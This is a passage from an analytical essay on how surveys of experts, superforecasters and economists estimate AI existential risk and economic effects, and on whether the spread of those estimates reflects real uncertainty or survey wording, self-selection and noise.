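A likely reason is that people asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 5 because those are small numbers on a scale of 100, without meaning a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. Asking for odds might instead push answers too low, since 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million can both feel like ways to write "hardly ever". It is unclear whether either median reflects what respondents believed, and many may have had no particular number in mind. Professional and hobby forecasters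 are probably less sensitive to the format, but a survey of people who rarely use small probabilities could produce almost any median, depending on how the question is asked.

The first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had another wording problem. The institute wanted to know how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, but the question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario had come closest. A panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, might answer 23% for the rapid scenario while thinking it had no chance of happening. The institute had reported the average answer of 23% as a probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, it revised the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

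### Who chooses to answer

The best-known figure for AI researchers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one question of the October 2023 survey, they asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

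The table compares the answers with those of two groups that had a stronger interest in the subject. The first was about 60 people who work on existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Their answers, from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, concern extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The second was the audience at a public event at Harvard University, who answered before it began.

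| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answered this version) | 5% | 16.2% |
| People working on existential risk | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience | 40–60% | 50.5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the Harvard figures, attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it. The Harvard question was also worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and the event took place more than two years after the researchers' survey.

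People within each group also disagreed. The researchers' mean was three times their median, which indicates that a minority gave very high estimates. The upper half must have averaged at least 27%, since the lower half averaged at most 5%. Among the people working on existential risk, the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50%, and the full range was 5 to 95%. The standard deviation of their answers was 24.2 percentage points, so by the formula for yes-or-no events, disagreement makes up about a quarter of the total variance and the uncertainty in each person's own probability makes up the rest.

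Self-selection could also explain the researchers' 5%. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who ignored her invitation, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people keen to be heard are more likely to reply, as are junior researchers with less email.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all. Some groups answered less often than others, but the biases partly offset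 each other. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied slightly less often and gave higher risk estimates.

The result for people who had barely considered the question makes activism an unlikely explanation for the 5%. But if researchers give the same number whether or not they have thought about the subject, the number may come more from the percentage format than from any analysis. The 5% matches the median for extinction in the institute's percentage question. In the Scientific American article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. AI Impacts says the estimates are rough, but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Three of its four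 related questions had a median of 5% and the other had 10%, so the result is at least stable across small changes in wording. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and was still preparing those results in October 2025.

A survey can also make AI researchers look unconcerned by asking what worries them most. When researchers answered an open question like this, only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

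### Does discussion close the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts and superforecasters would agree after exchanging arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Hadshar describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning persuasively as well as for predicting accurately.

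The experts and superforecasters began the tournament far apart and moved only slightly closer together. 80,000 Hours' *#200*, an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, puts the experts' estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters' at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, and describes the convergence between the groups as minimal. Individual answers differed far more than the medians. Even without the seven people who said exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

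The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical in April and May 2023. It chose them because they disagreed strongly. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Because of how the institute chose participants, these figures show how far apart two camps can be but don't measure disagreement among experts in general.

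Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. The participants expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, even a single well-chosen piece of evidence from the next few years would leave nearly all of their disagreement in place.

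Part of the gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe. When the organisers asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The concerned group's estimate was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, although the difference in percentage points rose from 20 to 31.

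Another part of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. But the answers suggest that many sceptics think AI will eventually be dangerous and doubt that the worst will happen this century.

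The disagreement persisted through weeks of discussion in both projects, so its main cause is probably different models or prior beliefs, not different evidence. Stubbornness or reluctance to back down in front of opponents could also explain why it persisted, although the tournament's superforecasters had good records of revising their views on ordinary political questions.

### Who was right about AI progress

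Some of the tournament's questions concerned events within a few years, so the Forecasting Research Institute could later compare the forecasts with what happened. It announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, as Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* notes.

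If every forecast had equalled its group's average, the superforecasters' Brier score on these outcomes would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.57. Both are worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50% each time.

The group that forecast AI progress more accurately was therefore also the more worried one, but this is weak evidence that the experts' risk estimates are more accurate too. Comparing two group averages can't show whether the people within each group who forecast AI progress best were the most worried. The AI questions also provide fewer independent tests than there are questions. Progress was faster than expected on several benchmarks at once, a common shock in Lahiri and Sheng's terms, so anyone who leaned towards rapid progress would have looked good on all of them. Finally, someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become may still be wrong about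 whether it will kill people.

A separate survey shows that high risk estimates are compatible with good forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans generally would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks of AI performance in 2025 were mostly accurate. But most respondents were worried, so the accuracy of the median is little help in judging whether less worried people would have done worse.

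Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts for the $100 billion harm event.

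### Separating the pace of AI from its effects

People may disagree about what AI will do to the world because they expect different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic impact is mostly about capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this and reached the opposite conclusion. The study covers growth, employment and inequality, not catastrophe, but its method shows how to measure which source of disagreement matters more.

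Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow AI progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Their median forecast for average annual US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall, 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. For the overall and rapid forecasts, each economist also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers fitted a normal curve to each person's answers.

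The economists gave no percentiles for slow or moderate progress, so the analysis combines those two scenarios and works out what each person must have believed about them. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a probability p. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of that person's overall growth forecast, and μᵣ and σᵣ² those of the rapid forecast. For the combined slow and moderate scenario, the mean and variance are then

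μₛ = (μ − pμᵣ) / (1 − p)

σₛ² = [σ² − pσᵣ² − p(1 − p)(μᵣ − μₛ)²] / (1 − p).

A hypothetical economist might give rapid progress a 20% chance and forecast growth of 4% in that case, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the economist's overall forecast is 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5, their forecast without rapid progress must be about 2.1%, with a standard deviation of about 1.05. Some people's answers imply a negative variance, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues removed those answers, excluding 7% of the economists' forecasts for this question.

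They then pooled all the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. The total standard deviation was 1.49 percentage points.

| Part of the variance | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | How unsure each economist is about growth when the scenario is given | 78.7% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | How much economists' growth forecasts differ for the same scenario | 16.1% |
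| Between scenarios, within forecasters | How unsure each economist is about which scenario will happen, weighted by its effect on growth | 4.9% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | How much economists' scenario probabilities differ, weighted in the same way | 0.3% |

The last two add up to 5.2%, which Karger and colleagues report as 5.1% because of rounding. The two kinds of disagreement total 16.4%, and nearly all of that is about what AI will do to growth at a given level of progress. Individual uncertainty accounts for the other 83.6%, so the economists would still have been very unsure about growth even if they had all agreed on their average forecasts.

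### Why the pace seems to matter so little

Despite the 0.3% figure, the economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on the result because they did not expect rapid progress to change growth much.

The formula makes this clear. Let Δ be the difference between the panel's average growth forecast with rapid progress and without it. Then

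between scenarios, within forecasters = Δ² × average of p(1 − p)

between scenarios, between forecasters = Δ² × variance of p.

This is the split for a yes-or-no event from the previous section, multiplied by Δ². The published shares imply that Δ was about one percentage point and that the standard deviation of p was about 8 points. Disagreement about the pace was about a fiftieth as large as disagreement about effects. If the economists had expected rapid AI progress to add five points to growth instead of one, with everything else unchanged, it would have been about half as large.

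In an example from the paper, the method gives Cunningham's answer. One forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2.0% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about the pace of progress accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%. Both forecasters expect much higher growth with rapid progress, so the probability they give it strongly affects their overall forecasts.

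Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about the pace. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the analysis counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the quartiles and the medians for each scenario suggests that this hidden disagreement accounts for 1 to 2% of the total variance, which is several times the reported 0.3% but much smaller than 16.1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that two people may picture different abilities under the same label. They think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks than in robotics.

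The sample may matter more than the method. Only a small fraction of the people invited took part, and those who expect AI to cause explosive growth were probably too few to affect the averages. The AI specialists in the study expected larger effects by mid-century than the economists did, with median growth of 5.3% in the rapid scenario compared with 3.5%. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept growth forecasts close to past rates.

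Disagreement over AI's effects accounts for more of the variance in longer-range forecasts. In forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, it made up 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI specialists. Disagreement over the pace of progress to 2030 still made up less than 1% in both groups.

A later comparison supports the conclusion about growth. In February 2026, the institute gave its standing panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original study, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both surveys.

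### Applying the same test to catastrophe

The panel's catastrophe forecasts allow a rougher version of this test. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe for 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In February 2026, the middle half of the panel's experts gave the rapid scenario a probability between 10 and 30%. If they all accepted the median risk figures and treated moderate progress like slow progress, their overall estimates of catastrophe would lie between 2.8 and 4.4%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would estimate only 10%.

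Differences over the pace of AI up to 2030 therefore can't explain gaps as large as the one between 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration, or the tournament's range from one in a million to 37%. Most of that spread must come from different expectations about what would happen in a given scenario. The surveys define the outcome differently, but this is unlikely to make the pace of AI a better explanation, since the tournament's question was about extinction, a narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

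However, what happens "in a given scenario" includes everything after 2030. Two people may both expect slow progress until then and still disagree about whether AI will surpass humans in 2040 or 2200. The sceptics' much higher estimates over a thousand years suggest that these differences in timing matter. A survey could separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger by asking for the risk in the decades after AI reaches a stated level of ability, whenever that happens.

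In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They differed on whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose safeguards in time.

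## Whether the spread of AI risk estimates is information or noise

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, investigates the reasons for this gap. Such a gap is not necessarily evidence that the risk itself is extremely uncertain.

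That conclusion depends on three premises. The estimates must differ because people have different evidence or judge it differently, not because of a survey's wording or its choice of respondents. The spread must also track the uncertainty that a well-informed person should have. Finally, the relationship between disagreement and uncertainty that economists have studied in repeated surveys with known outcomes must hold for a single event that may be decades away.

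### What produces the spread

Rounding accounts for less than 1% of the variance across economists' year-ahead growth forecasts. AI risk estimates depend far more on the form of the question. Asking for odds instead of a percentage lowered the median estimate of extinction risk about 750,000-fold. Differences between AI surveys therefore can't support the argument that disagreement measures uncertainty.

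Estimates of AI risk differ widely even within a single survey, where everyone answers the same question in the same format. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives the quartiles for AI-caused extinction from the 2022 persuasion tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' 75th percentile was only 1%.

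Some of the spread within a survey may still be noise, because people's own estimates fluctuate. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published six members' probabilities for an AI disaster, which one of them took to mean at least a million deaths within ten years. The answers were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40%. One forecaster reported oscillating between 0.2% and 20%, a wider range in relative terms than the whole group's. If all six fluctuated evenly over a range that wide, the fluctuations would produce about three-quarters of the group's variance on a logarithmic scale. The others may be steadier than that forecaster, and asking everyone again a few weeks later could show whether they are.

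Careful respondents may also differ because they expect different efforts to reduce the risk. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% without strong safeguards and 1% with them. One thinks safeguards are 90% likely and gives an overall risk of 2.9%. The other thinks they are 20% likely and gives 16.2%. Their estimates differ more than fivefold, but they disagree only about whether strong safeguards will be adopted. A growth forecast also depends on policy, but a central bank's next few decisions rarely change it this much.

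The best evidence that the spread reflects real differences in judgement comes from the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding are unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the premises behind disagreements about AI risk. For existential risk, causal beliefs make up 40% of the root disagreements but only 29% of all premises. Forecasts make up 26% of root disagreements and 11% of premises, while factual claims make up 19% of root disagreements and 39% of premises. People therefore seem to disagree more about what will follow from the facts than about the facts themselves.

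Differences in knowledge may still explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading about them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but the tournament participants had months to learn each other's arguments and still barely changed their estimates.

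The first premise is therefore partly true. Differences in judgement probably explain most of the gap between groups that have argued at length, but much less of the variation between surveys or among people who have barely thought about the question.

### Whether it matches the uncertainty people should have

Even among economists, disagreement tracks reported uncertainty only loosely. The correlation was 0.46 for American inflation forecasts between 1969 and 1999, and it was negative in the euro area before the financial crisis. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters give no separate histograms to compare with the spread of their estimates. The premise that disagreement measures uncertainty can then only mean that people's estimates differ about as much as a well-informed person's estimate could change with better evidence.

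The spread of AI risk estimates could easily be wider than a well-informed person's uncertainty. If some respondents have overlooked important evidence, a person who knew it would give their answers less weight. But the spread could also be too narrow, because people who read the same arguments may share the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this is common. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, that the AI safety community is insular, and that many forecasters already worried about existential risk before they took up forecasting. If all these people share an upward bias, it would raise their estimates without changing the spread. A shared downward bias would also leave the spread unchanged, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the case for one.

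New data eventually expose a bias that economic forecasters share, but almost no data can do this for AI risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend. Even a clear trend would apply to today's systems, not the future ones people fear. Forecasters must therefore rely heavily on their starting assumptions. The variety of those assumptions shows how freely people can choose them, but it doesn't measure how far the right estimate might be from the average.

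### From quarterly surveys to one distant event

Economists have mostly tested the link between disagreement and uncertainty at horizons of two years or less. Over longer horizons, unforeseen common shocks accumulate, and forecasters' reasons for disagreeing change. *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* (Ahn and Farmer, 2025) used the American survey to separate the effects of long-term beliefs, public information and private information. It found that in normal times, long-term beliefs drive disagreement about inflation at long horizons. Patton and Timmermann found similar results for growth. If AI forecasts work the same way, the spread of estimates for 2100 mostly shows how much people's general views of the world differ, and may hardly change when the danger changes.

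Economic forecasters also have a long record of scored forecasts, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. The nearest substitute is the tournament's record on shorter-term questions, 38 of which, out of 172, had known outcomes when the organisers first checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

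This result is weak evidence because the most and least accurate participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little difference in skill for risk estimates to correlate with. The questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, not just AI. Still, the result means that nobody can yet use forecasters' short-run record to decide which end of the spread to believe.

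Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record would not help much in judging forecasts of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would assign 1% to a one-in-a-million event, overestimating its probability by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answered different sets of ordinary questions, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

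Those numbers depend on a design that makes the comparison unusually hard. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A 10,000-fold exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is suspicious, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. A tournament of rare events could therefore reveal who habitually exaggerates small risks. It would not show whether they also exaggerate AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection too, and it is harder to answer.

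The third premise therefore has almost no support, though nothing shows that it is false. The risk may still be very uncertain because we lack relevant data and tested theory. That would be a good reason to think so even if everyone agreed on 5%, and it is a better reason than the range of people's answers.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can combine physics with the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists. The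 third is personal judgement, which they describe as guesswork that looks more authoritative because it comes with a number.

Their objection is partly political. They hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to explain the probability behind a restrictive rule. They do not object to academic forecasts of AI risk, or to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for lower-stakes policies, because forecasters can build a track record on those questions.

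Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024). She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In response to that claim, she asks how much. She accepts that estimates vary widely because people have different worldviews, but doesn't see this as a reason to stop making them.

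Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked in a comment why governments shouldn't also require that policies do more good than harm if the risk is high. A policy that passes the first test could fail the second by doing too little. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which responds to a later article by the pair, rejects the idea that governments can set some risks apart as "speculative" and give them low priority.

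There are strong reasons to doubt the AI risk estimates, and the economic surveys add another, since even forecasters with decades of feedback misjudge their own uncertainty. But unreliable estimates are not by themselves a reason for a government to hold back. Ignoring the risk amounts to acting as if it were close to zero, which nobody has justified either. Better forecasts would not settle whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions or those who want to continue without them, because that is a question of political principle.

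### One number or a range

Another position is that decision-makers need only the pooled probability. This is correct for a single decision that can't wait, as the split panel showed. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues in effect that even the pooled number need not be precise. Precautions are worthwhile even if there is only a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology that humanity might not survive.

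The spread of estimates matters even to someone who wants only one number, because when forecasters disagree, that number depends on how their estimates are pooled. The mean of Samotsvety's six answers is 17.3%, the median is 13%, and the published figure, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds, is 9.7%. A precaution that costs $12 and would prevent a $100 loss is worth buying at 13% or 17.3%, but not at 9.7%.

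A low threshold avoids this problem in Samotsvety's case, since all six forecasters gave estimates of 1% or more. It does not work for the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics' median was 0.12%. A threshold also does not show which precautions are worth their cost. A cheap precaution that is worth buying if the risk is 1% may be a poor choice if the risk is 20% and a more expensive one would remove much more of it.

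AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting both uncertainty and disagreement. In its example, the median expert thinks it is 20% likely that machines will be able to do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter above 60%. A reader who saw only the 20% median could wrongly assume that the experts mostly agreed.

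Ranges have their own drawbacks. An official can pick whichever end suits a policy already chosen, and the public may mistake a range of opinions for a margin of error. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, also argues against replacing a precise estimate with a vague phrase. Lewis recommends that someone whose best guess is 0.37 say so and add how far they expect it to move after more thought, perhaps up or down by a factor of two. The expected movement describes how firmly one person holds an estimate, whereas AI Impacts' range describes how much people differ. A government deciding whether to act now or wait for more research could use both, along with the pooled number.

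### What the spread can be used for

Even if the spread doesn't measure uncertainty, it can still be useful, most reliably as a minimum for the panelists' average error. The standard deviation of Samotsvety's six answers is about 15 percentage points, so the forecasters must typically be at least that far from whatever probability the evidence supports. The organisers of a survey of AI researchers, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, similarly wrote that the variety of answers "limits the number of them who can be close to the truth." This reasoning doesn't require a record of scored forecasts, but it does assume that everyone was estimating the same thing and that the evidence supports one probability. It sets no maximum error, and it applies to the average panelist, not to the pooled estimate, which could be exactly right or much further off.

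The spread is less reliable as a sign that uncertainty is changing. A sudden large increase in a stable panel would be worth investigating, because such jumps have sometimes accompanied greater uncertainty in economic surveys. But the spread also changes when the level of the estimates changes. If all six Samotsvety forecasters halved their probabilities, the standard deviation would fall from about 15 percentage points to under 8, even though the highest estimate would still be 40 times the lowest. Researchers who track the spread should therefore measure it in odds as well as percentage points.

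Hickman's main example of informative change is a change in the level of a forecast. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. That rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, the variance implied by the forecast went from 0.22 to 0.25 and then to 0.21, so it hardly reflected how much the forecasters had learned. Some of them may have been reacting to troop movements, diplomacy and intelligence reports. AI risk forecasters have no such stream of closely related evidence, and no outcome within weeks will show whether they were right to change their estimates.

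A wide spread is most useful as a reason to look for the underlying questions that divide people, though researchers need forecasters' other answers to identify them. In the tournament, both groups gave a chance of around 90% that someone will develop "powerful AI" by 2100, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). So their disagreement about extinction must come mainly from what they expected to happen afterwards, or from how soon they expected powerful AI to arrive. The spread remains useful even if every estimate is badly wrong, because people can test the underlying claims one by one.

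The spread shows where experts' answers lie and shouldn't be read as a confidence interval for the true risk, which may fall outside it. Murphy and colleagues say that the percentile bands in their charts are not confidence intervals. Different groups also produce different bands, although the true risk can't depend on which group a researcher surveys.

The usual formula for sampling error also can't show how close the estimates are to the true risk. About 60 people who work on existential risk gave a mean estimate of 34.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 28% to 40%, but that interval would describe the average opinion in their field. Surveying 6,000 of them would shrink it to about a tenth of its width but would not reduce any error they all share.

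For a yes-or-no event, a single outcome can't show whether the range of forecasts was right. In the survey by Murphy and colleagues, the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 10 to 50% for the chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Whether or not this happens, the correct probability could have been 20%, 50% or 90%. Finding out which would require the outcomes of many similar questions, and there will be no large set of similar AI catastrophes to check.

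### If the estimates converge

The spread of estimates could narrow without anyone learning more about the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe one way this could happen. The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Now that the results are public, participants in a similar tournament could do well by starting from the published medians and adjusting them slightly, and they would be more tempted to do so when there is less evidence.

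Repeated surveys can have the same effect without such rewards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that the Delphi study of 24 AI risks questioned 272 experts in three rounds. Between rounds, some experts may have moved towards the group's answer because the others had good reasons, or only because they were outnumbered. The estimates can also converge because the most worried or most sceptical experts drop out.

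Agreement on an overall forecast can hide uncertainty about the case that matters most. Half of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast average US growth between 2 and 3% for 2025–2029. When they were asked to assume rapid AI progress, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5%. The standard deviation, when it also included each economist's own uncertainty, was 1.49 percentage points for the overall forecast and 1.98 for the forecast assuming rapid progress. The overall forecasts were close together partly because most economists in the survey thought rapid progress was unlikely.

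Convergence could be bad news, for example if everyone who now says 1% moved to the concerned group's 20%. Its significance depends on the level on which people converge and their reasons for moving. Convergence would be more persuasive if forecasters had said in advance which evidence would change their minds, and had revised their estimates privately after that evidence appeared. Even then, they might all have overlooked the same thing.

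### What better surveys could ask

Most AI risk surveys collect one probability from each person, which can't distinguish a firm 10% from a hesitant one. Organisers could also ask for a range, but people may interpret "range" differently. It would be more precise to ask what people expect to believe later. A forecaster at 10% might see an 80% chance that their estimate will have fallen to 5% by 2030 and a 20% chance that it will have risen to 30%. These answers are consistent because the later estimates, weighted by those chances, average 10%. They also imply that the forecaster expects to remove only about a ninth of the outcome's variance by then. Someone else at 10% who expects to be at either 1% or 91% by 2030 has more reason to wait for the evidence.

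To measure how estimates change, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with its standing panel, and its survey published in June 2026 repeated a question from the first round a year earlier. Asking a random part of the panel the same question again after two weeks, with no major news in between, would show how much of the spread comes from people's own inconsistency.

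Conditional questions can show which beliefs people disagree about. The institute already asks for the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. It could also ask for the risk with and without a specified set of safeguards, which would separate views about AI from views about politics. Officials need these estimates anyway to know how much a policy would change the risk.

Such questions can also catch inconsistencies that a survey asking only for the total risk would miss. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total, so at least one of the three numbers must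 change.

The hardest task is finding questions that bear on the long-term risk and will be answered in the next few years. Researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to generate 75 candidate questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. With so few judges, the ratio is very uncertain, and even questions nine times as informative as the popular ones could settle little.

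The Forecasting Research Institute's question about an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage shows how a short-run question might work. Panelists said that, if such an event occurs by 2050, there is an even chance it will occur by 2035. The median expert put the probability of an event by 2050 at 62%, which implies about 31% by 2035, and people can check the outcome within a decade. That outcome alone would be weak evidence about extinction. It would be more informative if panelists had also recorded how they would revise their extinction estimates after such an event, and after a decade without one.

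Scoreable questions should not replace direct ones, as the confusion over the panel's "rapid progress" question showed. The organisers had asked people to predict the panel's later verdict so that they could score the answers in 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how this indirect wording can change the answer. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person would give a 36% chance that the panel will report rapid progress. titotal recommends asking people for their own belief first and then, separately, for a prediction of the panel's verdict that researchers can score.
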